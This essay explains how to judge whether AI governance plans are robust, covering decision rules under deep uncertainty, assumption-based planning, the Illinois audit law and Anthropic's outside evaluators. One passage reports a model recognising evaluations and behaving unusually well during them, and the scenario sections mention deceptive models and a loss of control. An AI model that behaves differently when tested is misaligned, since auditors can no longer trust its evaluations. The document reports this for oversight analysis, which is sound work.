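# How to judge whether an AI governance plan is robust enough to advocate

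## What does it mean for a governance plan to be robustly good?

AI governance is the laws, norms, company policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. A governance plan is a proposal to change these. It specifies a goal for AI, who must act, and the rules or tools they would use. A plan can be as short as "governments should keep a register of the most powerful AI chips and require a licence from anyone who gathers a large number of them in one place", or it can run to hundreds of pages and cover treaties, inspectorates and emergency powers. People write these plans without knowing how fast the technology will advance or how companies and rival states will respond. A plan is robust if it does acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if it isn't the best plan in any of them.

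Arguments about such plans often confuse three judgements. The merit of a plan is the good it would do if the actors it names adopted it. Its feasibility is the chance that they will. The value of advocating it is the difference that public argument for it makes, which can be negative even for a plan of great merit, for instance if legislators adopt the plan's name but leave out its safeguards. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI governance grants of Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, distinguished these judgements in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023). He listed policies that he thought would lower the risk from AI, said that some had better political prospects than others, and added that his short post did not tell readers exactly what to advocate. On global agreements, he thought regulation was necessary but had seen no proposal that he expected to be both feasible and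 effective, and these two views are consistent.

Robustness is first of all a question about merit, though the answer feeds into the later decision whether to back a plan in public.

### Deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, informed people cannot agree on how the world works or how likely its possible futures are. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an overview from the American research organisation RAND, adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018), a paper on water supply and flood protection, offers a practical test: uncertainty is deep when analysts can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood, sometimes because they lack the knowledge and sometimes because the parties to the decision do not agree. An insurer setting fire premiums does not face this problem, because it knows roughly how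 many houses will burn next year, even though it does not know which ones.

Forecasters disagree widely about when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed AGI forecasts for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median date for the full automation of labour, in the same 2023 survey, was 2116. Changing how a question is framed can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. The central estimates from prediction markets and models of computing power fall in the 2030s.

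Some of that spread comes from different definitions of the target, but much of it remains when everyone uses the same definition. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. A planner cannot simply rely on the forecasters with the best record, because the field has no body of resolved forecasts to score them on. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, in which AI progress to 2030 ranges from a plateau to acceleration. The OECD judged the evidence too thin to rule any of them out. Regulators also know less than the companies they regulate, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats that gap as lasting.

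Values divide people as well. A government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently.

Even under deep uncertainty, trends in computing power and investment give some information about the near term, as Sarma and colleagues stress. They draw a comparison with defence planners, who prepare for a plausible and grave contingency without first agreeing on its probability. But deep uncertainty does rule out choosing one forecast and building the plan that suits it best.

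### The search for "robustly good" policies

In the AI debate, the search goes back largely to Muehlhauser's *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), which explains why Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find AI governance work worth funding. Longtermism is the view that the effects of present choices on the far future deserve great weight. Muehlhauser was looking for what he called intermediate goals. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023) defined these as goals more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. A comparable goal in global health would be a cheaper malaria vaccine.

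Muehlhauser named three bottlenecks. First, few people had both the longtermist outlook and the skills for the work. Second, funders could have supported people who were pursuing the right intermediate goals for other reasons, but they did not know which goals those were. Third, it was hard to define research projects that would identify them. He had spent hundreds of hours on candidate goals with other veterans of the field, and he reported "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue". The veterans disagreed even about whether faster or slower AI progress lowers the risk of catastrophe. Anyone unsure of that cannot say whether a rule that slows AI down helps or harms, even if the rule is well drafted.

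He suspected that agreement had shrunk in the preceding years, though he acknowledged that the growing number of veterans might explain this. Research had brought a little clarity but had not shown which goals are "robustly good to pursue", because the answer depends on many factors and researchers had studied only a few in depth.

The essay is one grantmaker's account of private conversations within a movement he estimated at a few thousand people, and its standard, benefit to the long-run future, is demanding. Muehlhauser still thought some things were worth doing. Open Philanthropy already backed a few goals it considered clearly good, including certain lines of research on making AI systems reliably do what their designers want. He recommended that individuals build skills and credibility to use once the situation became clearer.

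Open Philanthropy later commissioned a survey from Rethink Priorities, a think tank. In October and November 2022, its researchers sent the survey to 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. The questions covered 53 possible intermediate goals, how respondents would feel about funding for each, and each respondent's "theory of victory", the high-level plan by which humanity might manage advanced AI well. The sample came from the same community whose lack of agreement had prompted the survey, so even a strong majority would be agreement among people with similar starting points.

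In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about safety practices and found overwhelming support for many of them, including risk assessment before release and third-party audits. This is compatible with Muehlhauser's finding because the two concern different judgements. An expert can think that every company should let outsiders audit its models and still doubt that a law requiring audits would improve the world's long-run prospects, since such a law might favour large incumbents or push development elsewhere. Agreement on good practices is useful for designing a plan, but it doesn't establish whether the plan as a whole does good.

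In April 2023 Muehlhauser proposed twelve policies, including licences for the most capable models, independent safety testing, incident reporting, and a means of shutting down large computing clusters in an emergency. He warned that further analysis, or experience with the policies in force, might show that any of them did more harm than good. He had already changed his mind about subsidies for American chip manufacturing and AI research. A year earlier he had weakly favoured them, but he now weakly expected them to do harm because they might bring advanced AI sooner, and he added that more analysis could change his mind again. His standard had also changed, from asking in 2021 which goals were robustly good to listing in 2023 policies that would reduce risk "in expectation".

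Others have kept to the stricter question. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that neither expertise nor forecasting gives reliable predictions about AI, so strategists should judge each option across several plausible futures. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh reports that some proposals look excellent until he traces their effects through a concrete scenario, and he is willing to endorse only two recommendations.

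The newest list is much longer. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They consider the possibility that AI systems will soon do most AI research, and are unsure whether governments should ever slow that process. They therefore look for preparatory steps that meet five criteria: the step targets only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm; it barely slows the spread of existing AI; it costs little, or clearly benefits people, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely; it does not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries; and it creates no regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. One step that meets them is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing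 body.

One paper makes two recommendations and the other makes 23, a large difference given their similar aims. Some of the difference comes from their subject matter, and some may come from the tests their authors apply.

### Four decision rules

McPhail and colleagues point out that calculating robustness generally requires a list of options, a measure of how well each one does, and a list of futures, whatever the method. The analyst gives each plan *x* a score *f*(*x*, *s*) in each future *s*. A decision rule then turns each plan's scores into a ranking or a verdict.

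The most familiar rule is to maximize expected value. The analyst assigns each future a probability *p*(*s*), multiplies each plan's score in that future by the probability, adds up the products for each plan, and chooses the plan with the largest total. Someone who sees no reason to think one future more likely than another can give them all equal weight, a practice that goes back to Laplace. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses the climate policy work of the philosopher John Broome, who defends expected value even where the evidence does not fix the probabilities. Broome says we should make the best estimates we can and stick with the theory because it is so well founded. Critics answer that the plan that looks best under one guess may be disastrous under another that the evidence allows just as well.

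A more cautious planner can use the maximin rule, which doesn't require probabilities. She finds each plan's lowest score and chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest. McPhail and colleagues trace the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald.

Leonard Savage's rule compares plans by their regret. The regret of plan *x* in future *s* is the highest score that any available plan reaches in *s*, minus *x*'s own score, *f*(*x*, *s*). The planner chooses the plan whose largest regret in any future is smallest. This rule counts missed opportunities as well as disasters, so a harmless plan can have a large regret if a much better one was available.

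Finally, Herbert Simon observed that people often look for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. A planner using this rule sets a minimum standard *t* and accepts any plan that scores at least *t* in every future. A softer version counts the share of futures in which a plan meets the standard. This rule is closest to the everyday sense of "robust", and several plans may pass it, or none.

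### One table, different winners

Suppose a legislature is considering a broad treaty that limits AI development, a law that requires transparency and audits, and no new rules. The goal is to avoid a catastrophe from AI. A score of 0 means we are as close to that goal as we are today, and higher scores are better. The scores are based on the assumption that the treaty is a harmful distraction when progress is slow, ends a dangerous race when rivals cooperate, and restricts those who obey it when hostile rivals cheat.

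*Invented numbers, for illustration only*

| Plan | Slow progress | Fast progress, cooperative rivals | Fast progress, hostile rivals | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad treaty | -2 | 12 | -6 | 1.33 | 5.6 | -6 | 7 |
| Transparency and audits | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.2 | 1 | 9 |
| No new rules | 2 | -5 | -3 | -2 | -3.2 | -5 | 17 |

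With equal weights, audits score slightly higher than the treaty, at 1.67 against 1.33. If a planner instead gives the cooperative future a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, the treaty wins by a wide margin, 5.6 to 2.2. A much smaller change is enough to reverse the order. If the other two futures share the remaining weight equally, the treaty leads once the cooperative future's weight exceeds 5/14, or about 36 per cent, compared with 33 per cent under equal weighting. Two planners could therefore back different plans because they differ by three percentage points on the goodwill of rival powers, which nobody can measure that precisely.

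Audits have by far the best worst case. Their lowest score is 1, compared with -6 for the treaty and -5 for having no rules.

Ranking the plans by regret reverses the order again. The best scores available in the three futures are 2, 12 and 1, so the treaty has regrets of 4, 0 and 7, with a maximum of 7. Audits have regrets of 1, 9 and 0, with a maximum of 9. That maximum comes from the cooperative future, where a country that settled for audits gave up the chance of a far more effective treaty. The maximum regret for no new rules is 17.

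The result of the minimum-standard test depends on where the standard is set. At 0, only audits pass in every future. At 2, no plan does, and each of the three passes in exactly one.

The choice of measure matters just as much. The scores compare each future with today, but an advocate might instead ask whether a plan beats doing nothing, which is closer to what Muehlhauser meant by net positive. Compared with no new rules, audits score -1, 8 and 4. They serve the goal slightly worse when progress is slow, presumably because of cost and paperwork, so the safest plan in the table is not net positive in every future. The -1 only slightly weakens the case for audits, but it would be wrong to promise that they "can't hurt".

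So the word "robust" has no definite meaning until the person using it states the futures, the measure and the rule. "Low-regret" also needs defining. The five criteria of Fist and colleagues mostly guard against harm and waste, including in the future where the danger never arrives. They do not make the comparison that Savage's rule requires, between each step and the best plan available in each future. Audits in the table are low-regret in the everyday sense, since they cost little and never do much damage, but their largest regret is bigger than the treaty's. A package of modest measures can leave a great deal undone in the future where strong measures would have worked. Fist and colleagues partly address this by including investment in verification technology, which lets each party to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, so that a stronger agreement remains possible later.

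Real cases show the same instability. McPhail and colleagues compared rules on three water problems, including the supply of the Adelaide region in Australia and the operation of Lake Como in Italy. The results supported their view that two rules tend to agree when they process the scores in similar ways, or when one option beats another in nearly all the futures that count. If one option is better in every future, each of the usual rules ranks it first. Rules are most likely to disagree when each option does best in different futures, as the treaty and the audits do.

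Their advice on choosing a rule carries over to AI reasonably well. A minimum standard suits a hard constraint, such as a city that must not run out of water. A regret measure suits a planner who also worries about spending heavily on something that turns out not to be needed. The worse the consequences of failure, the more weight the bad futures deserve. That last point favours caution in AI, where the feared failure is a global catastrophe, but it doesn't settle which plan is the cautious one, because both action and inaction could lead to bad futures.

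### Are worst-case rules too fearful?

Many decision theorists distrust rules that depend only on extremes. If the treaty's score in the cooperative future rose from 12 to 1,200, a planner who follows maximin would still reject it, because its worst score would not have changed. She would give up an enormous benefit to avoid a loss of a few points in a future that may be very unlikely. The regret rule takes account of the benefit, but it too depends on a single number for each plan, the largest regret. McPhail and colleagues place both rules at the most risk-averse end of their scale. Mogensen and Thorstad raise a related objection to rules that use only the most extreme probability estimates. Suppose two tax policies do about equally well when markets behave as in the textbook and about equally badly when market failures accumulate, but only one does well in moderately bad conditions. That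 policy is surely more robust, yet a rule based only on the extremes cannot capture the difference.

Whoever writes the list of futures can also steer the result, perhaps without noticing. A fourth future, again invented, might be one in which a hostile state steals secrets from the auditors. If the treaty scores 0 there, audits -8, and no new rules 0, the best worst case becomes -5, and it belongs to no new rules, the plan that did worst on almost every other count. Deleting a future can matter as much as adding one. Without the cooperative future, the regret rule selects audits instead of the treaty. Under equal weighting, splitting the cooperative future into two variants with identical scores raises the treaty's average to 4 and that of audits only to 2, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the world.

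Defenders of robustness reply that people can argue about a list in the open. A critic can object that the theft of audit secrets is far-fetched, or add it if it has been neglected and show what changes. It is much harder to argue about a single probability that an expert has reached privately. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that analysis built on predictions can undermine trust where surprise is certain, and he wants experts and the public to work out robust options together. Each round of his approach, Robust Decision Making, ends with a search for futures in which the favoured plan fails. The analysts then add those futures or change the plan, and start again, usually using computer models.

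The reply is partly successful. It makes the choice of futures visible, which is better than hiding an estimate, but it leaves open how far-fetched a future must be before it is dropped from the list, and that is hard to settle without some thought about likelihood. Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that the method still relies on probabilities implicitly. Saying that a plan does well in "most" futures means counting them, and counting gives each one equal weight, much as Laplace did. It is probably sensible to try several rules and several lists. If a plan does well on nearly all of them, its advocates can fairly call it "robust". If it wins only under one rule or one set of weights, they should say which.

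Five questions help to fill in a row of scores for a real proposal. What has to be true for the plan to work? Does it still work if AI develops faster, slower or differently than expected? Will the companies and governments it depends on cooperate? What happens if legislators weaken it, if it collapses, or if someone abuses the powers it creates? Would people with other views of AI risk also want it?

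## What has to be true for the plan to work?

A law that requires AI companies to hire auditors achieves little if no competent auditors are available. Every plan depends on assumptions, such as the availability of auditors, and planners seldom write them all down. To judge whether a plan would still work if some of them turned out to be false, a reader first has to list them.

### Taking a proposal apart

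*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out a simple procedure for working out what has to be true for a plan to work. It involves asking four questions about each proposal, which are why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how. The answers are a goal, such as preventing catastrophes, an area of activity, such as the testing of models, the actors, and their tools.

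A reader can find the assumptions by comparing the answers, and CSET derives three further questions from them. Which risks are important, and who should have primary oversight of the most capable AI? Do the actors named in the proposal exist, and can they use the tools it gives them? Would those tools achieve the goal? For instance, a proposal that relies on incident reports needs a consistent way of writing them, or regulators will not be able to compare them.

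Narayanan and colleagues tried the procedure on five American proposals from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's description of its safety procedures, a "zero trust" programme from three civil society groups, a paper by 24 scholars on regulating frontier AI, California's vetoed bill SB 1047, and four US senators' framework on extreme risks.

Four of the five plans depend on a government with enough talent and capacity for technical work such as setting standards. Four depend on an industry of outside auditors with the capacity and access to examine frontier systems, and four on developers who can turn general guidance into practice. All five depend on companies disclosing how they develop AI, on frameworks or standards for managing risk, and on some exchange of information between developers, users and government.

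The proposals overlapped far less on techniques. Preventing model theft, watermarking AI output, tracing harms to an AI system and monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power each appeared in only two or three proposals, and not always the same ones. Only one technique, identifying and tracking risks before they cause harm, appeared in four.

These counts measure how many plans depend on a condition, not whether the condition holds. Narayanan and colleagues themselves cite research on obstacles to a sound audit industry, from auditors who lack independence to badly scoped standards. A gap in their tables is weak evidence of disagreement, since the proposal may just not have mentioned the point. The counts are most useful to an official who hasn't yet chosen a plan, because money spent on a condition that four or five plans share will help whichever of them is adopted. But the CSET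 authors point out that if several plans rely on the same few auditors, adopting more than one plan could overload those auditors.

The paper does not rank the five proposals or judge their merit. It also leaves out a fifth question, "when", because the proposals rarely discussed the order of measures. As a result, nobody can tell whether the drafters thought a capable audit industry already existed or expected one to develop. A law with a start date could fail if that industry isn't ready by then.

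A count also doesn't show how much depends on an assumption. SB 1047 was the only one of the five to assume that a developer can shut a model down completely and that a computing provider can cut a customer off completely. If either proved impossible, part of the bill's emergency provisions would have failed.

### Which assumptions carry the weight

RAND researchers developed assumption-based planning, a method for weighing assumptions, for the US Army around 1990. The Army had been projecting trends up to thirty years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains that trends lose their predictive power when the future is very uncertain, and the collapse of the Soviet empire had just made even the near future uncertain. The method instead starts with an existing plan and looks for ways it could fail. It has five steps, which Dewar's later book of the same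 title illustrates with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio.

The planner first lists the plan's assumptions and identifies the load-bearing ones, whose failure would make the plan fail or force a major change to it. In a plan to host a guest on Friday, the assumption that the guest is free that day is load-bearing, while an assumption about traffic probably isn't.

She then asks which of these assumptions could fail within the plan's lifetime. A spouse will almost certainly be free for a birthday dinner, for example, but a first date may well say no. She decides how far ahead the plan looks, then searches for changes that could plausibly break an assumption in that period, even if they're unlikely. This step depends heavily on imagination. Dewar gives the example of American officers in 1940 who dismissed out of hand the suggestion that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii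 from the air.

For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, the planner sets a signpost, an observable event or measurement that shows the assumption is failing. If a plan assumes dry weather, a forecast of rain on Friday morning would be a signpost. Dewar and colleagues add that a signpost should be unambiguous and that nobody should be able to use it to mislead the planner. The second requirement matters a good deal when companies report on themselves.

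The planner also looks for shaping actions, which help an assumption come true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Booking a table and having an unreliable car repaired are shaping actions. Asking a neighbour on Thursday whether his car might be free on Friday is a hedging action. Hedging actions are harder to think of because the planner has to suppose the assumption has already failed and plan again from there. Dewar and colleagues recommend writing out a plausible scenario in which it has failed. The last three steps can come in any order.

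The evidence that all this works is thin. Dewar reports that a typical application turns up at least one or two hidden assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume an endless boom. This surprised the head of planning, and the market fell before the company had properly considered the alternative. Both of these are anecdotes from the method's inventors. Dewar and colleagues concede that no short trial could prove a planning method's worth, and that the result is only as good as the insight of the people using it.

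The method does make a plan easier to criticize, which is useful. Dewar suggests presenting the list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of". Readers then tend to add the missing ones, including some of the most critical.

### Two ways of checking a developer from outside

Suppose the goal is for someone outside a frontier AI company to establish whether it is managing its risks properly. In 2026, two quite different versions of this idea went beyond the proposal stage in the United States.

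The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July. Its audit rules apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that earned, with their affiliates, over $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage. From 1 January 2028, each must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California's and New York's laws lack this audit. Both states require safety frameworks, but neither has a clear way to verify that companies follow them, according to Akerman, another law firm.

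The other version is voluntary. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

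By 15 October, Anthropic had given employee-level access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had still only promised an equivalent, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The two versions may yet converge, because *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from November, proposes that legislation include both audits and embedded evaluators.

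Both versions need skilled checkers with enough access, enough independence and some power to act, but the details differ.

| Condition | What must hold for the Illinois audits | What must hold for embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | By 2028, enough auditors can judge a frontier developer's compliance and internal controls | A small team can keep up with a large company and interpret tests of its models |
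| Access | Auditors can work properly under the security rules that developers impose | The categories that the company withholds contain nothing essential |
| Independence | Auditors report bad news about a client that chose them and pays them | Evaluators report bad news about a company that invited them in |
| Power to act | Frameworks are worth complying with, and the state acts on bad reports | People outside respond to what the evaluators publish, and the company keeps its promise |

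### Skill

At least one outside organisation can find serious fault with a frontier developer's safety case. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on unpublished material from the company, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. That doesn't mean the risk is high, but auditors have to be able to make this sort of judgement about a developer's argument.

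An auditing industry needs more than one capable organisation. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that METR was the only evaluator at the top level of Anthropic's scheme in October, although Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture. The Illinois act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. If the standards for frontier AI are still badly scoped in 2028, an auditor could follow them without learning much about safety.

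Staffing is also a problem for the embedded team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. This is one practitioner's opinion, and he still welcomes the arrangement, but his worry about workload is reasonable.

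Even a large and expert team would have trouble evaluating models that recognise a test. In September 2025 evaluators at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and then seemed to behave unusually well. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model openly showed this awareness about 13 per cent of the time. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, though the model still did at least as well as its predecessors. An auditor who looked only at the test scores could have judged the model too favourably. The evaluators could spot the problem from what the model said and did, but Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model to test how far it affected behaviour.

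### Access

METR's team has company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but it cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though the company says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, quotes a person familiar with earlier dealings who said that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks. So the assumption that the excluded material contains nothing essential is open to doubt, and outsiders cannot check it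 directly.

The Illinois auditor's position is stronger on paper, because the law entitles it to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may restrict note-taking, forbid copying and insist that auditors read documents on its premises. No one knows yet whether an auditor can do thorough work under those conditions, and the first audits are not due until 2028.

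### Independence

Illinois bars an audit if the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other, and developers may not make payment depend on the result. But developers still choose the auditor and pay the fee, so an auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to go easy on its client even if it owns no shares.

Anthropic similarly requires that its evaluators have no stake in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that banks don't pick their examiners. Experts raised the same concern about Anthropic and OpenAI in CNA's story. A few days before the October announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers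 could publish.

METR obtained better terms than those reports suggested. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can only require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR's criticism of the February risk report is further evidence that it will publish unwelcome conclusions. The terms don't extend to every evaluator, though. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

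### Power to act

The Illinois auditor can describe a developer's failings and recommend improvements, but enforcement depends on the state. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue. The Attorney General also works from a report that the developer has redacted, though the developer can redact only on grounds listed in the act, such as trade secrets and public safety.

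A more basic weakness is that the auditor checks the developer against a framework the developer wrote itself, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The developer can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company with a weak framework could follow it and pass every audit. To find this weakness, a reader has to ask CSET's question about whether the tools would achieve the goal, not only whether competent auditors exist.

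METR's main power is to publish. A public warning from people with inside knowledge would be hard to ignore, so that power may be considerable, but it works only if customers, legislators or the company itself respond. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it wants, and OpenAI can do the same with its pledge.

### From a list to a better plan

For Illinois, the most worrying assumptions are that developers will write demanding frameworks and that enough independent, competent auditors will exist by 2028. The plan depends just as much on access, but access is somewhat less vulnerable because the law guarantees it.

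A signpost for the supply of auditors could be the number of organisations that, by mid-2027, have no financial ties to developers, employ people with frontier safety experience and have published a method for auditing a framework. If there are only one or two, the state has about six months' warning. A developer's assurance that it has found suitable auditors would be a poor signpost, because the developer has an interest in saying so. As shaping actions, the state or a charitable foundation could pay for training and better audit standards. Work inside Anthropic may also train people who later become auditors.

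If the audits were superficial, officials would still learn something from other reports the act already requires. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and every three months they must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. But these reports come from the companies, so they can't fully replace an outsider's view.

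The most vulnerable assumption behind embedded evaluators is that the company will keep consenting to them. Warning signs would include a complaint from METR about redactions, a longer list of excluded subjects, or an OpenAI scheme that never gets a named evaluator. Writing the access terms into law, as Amodei now proposes, would be a shaping action, but it would also remove some of the discretion that makes the current arrangement easy for a company to accept.

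### Five assumptions at 80 per cent

Advocates often defend each assumption separately and forget that the plan needs all of them. Suppose that the Illinois audits depend on five conditions: skilled auditors, sufficient access, independence, demanding frameworks and a state that acts on the results. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that each has an 80 per cent chance of holding and that they are independent in the statistical sense, so that learning whether one holds says nothing about the others. The chance that all five hold is

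0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.328,

or about 33 per cent. For the whole plan to have an 80 per cent chance, each condition would need a chance of about 96 per cent.

This is a useful warning against relying on many assumptions that each look safe, but it can be badly wrong as an estimate because assumptions about the same plan are rarely independent. Narayanan and colleagues point out in an appendix that a belief about who should oversee AI depends on whether that body has the resources, and that a belief about a tool's effectiveness depends on whether the problem it addresses is real. The evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that outside evaluators' access and skill are linked too, because evaluators who can look inside a model can interpret its test results better.

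Imagine, then, that all five conditions depend partly on political support for auditing. Give strong support a probability of 75 per cent. With it, each condition holds with a probability of 95 per cent, and without it, 35 per cent. Each condition still has an 80 per cent chance overall, since 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. But the chance that all five hold is now

0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵ = 0.58,

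or 58 per cent. If the five always stood or fell together, it would be 80 per cent. Correlation can also work the other way. If companies gave the deepest access only to evaluators they expected to be friendly, good access would make independence less likely. In the extreme case, where exactly one of the five conditions fails in every future and each is equally likely to be the one, every condition still has an 80 per cent chance and the plan never works. The five separate figures are therefore compatible with any overall chance from 0 to 80 per cent.

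Substitutes also change the calculation, because multiplying the probabilities assumes that every condition is indispensable. If a bad audit report could lead to change either through the Attorney General or through pressure from large customers, and each route independently had an 80 per cent chance of working, at least one would work 96 per cent of the time. Hedging with a back-up that good for each of the five conditions would raise the plan's chance from 33 to about 82 per cent. Conditions can also be partly met. An auditor with mediocre access may still catch a company that ignores its own framework, so the 67 per cent chance, without back-ups, that at least one condition falls short overstates the chance that the plan is useless.

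Nobody knows the real probabilities, but each extra condition a plan needs can only lower its chances. A back-up helps to the extent that it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the thing it replaces. The Illinois audits and the embedded evaluators both need people who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies that build them. A shortage of such people could disable both, so they may be weaker back-ups for each other than they look, even though the audits rest on law and the evaluators on a company's consent.

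## Does the plan still work if AI develops faster, slower or differently?

Drafters make a forecast whenever they write a definition, a threshold or a date into a plan. The Illinois audits, for example, start in January 2028 and cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The start date makes sense if little goes badly wrong before then, and the threshold makes sense if the most dangerous models are also the ones that took the most computation to train.

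### Four ways to be wrong about the future

A planner can be wrong about what drives AI progress as well as about its speed. Developers may use more computation in training, when a model learns from data. They may let the finished model use more computation each time it answers (inference compute), for example by reasoning at length or by trying many solutions and keeping the best. Or they may find better algorithms, which achieve more with the same amount of computation. A rule based only on training computation can miss progress that comes from inference compute or better algorithms.

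Whether a plan works also depends on how hard AI is to make safe and how widely it spreads. A few companies might keep the best models on their own servers, or developers might publish "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Slow progress can still be dangerous if criminals can download the models, and fast progress may be manageable if AI turns out to be easy to make safe.

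Advocates can test a plan against existing scenarios instead of writing their own. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, published *The future of AI*. It describes five scenarios, from stagnation to runaway progress, each with two endings.

| Scenario | Speed | Main driver | Safety | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Slow, with a late jump in one ending | Good training data runs out, and developers make small models cheaper | Few serious incidents in one ending; outsiders strip a model's safeguards in the other | Very wide, including models that run on phones |
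| Big AI | Moderate | Computing power, including longer reasoning | Agents still need human oversight | Wide use, but a few American companies own the best models |
| Diplomacy | Fast until an incident slows it | AI that helps to train better AI | Hard, and researchers solve it in only one ending | Governments restrict release of the strongest models |
| Arms race | Fast | State money and AI-written software | Neglected | The strongest systems serve secret military projects |
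| Take-off | Runaway | AI systems that do AI research | Minimal checks; people lose control in one ending | Very wide, partly through open Chinese models |

To build the set, CFG started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can at least triple the speed of AI research. There are 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the stories with help from 20 outside experts. It chose not to assign probabilities to them.

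CFG's list leaves out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG did not think such futures unlikely, but considered misuse more relevant to policymakers. A ban on open models would do the most harm in these futures, so a fair test of such a proposal has to include them.

The Diplomacy scenario shows how the same rule can have different effects. The United States and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public. In one ending, the ban is a useful stopgap while researchers learn to detect whether a model is being deceptive, and governments build a licensing treaty on that success. In the other, developers switch to models whose reasoning people cannot read, and the ban hinders safety research by keeping outside researchers away from the models they need to study. The scenario is not evidence of how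 likely either ending is, but it shows that the ban depends on the assumption that safety research can keep up even if most researchers have no access to the newest models.

### Why lawmakers count computing operations

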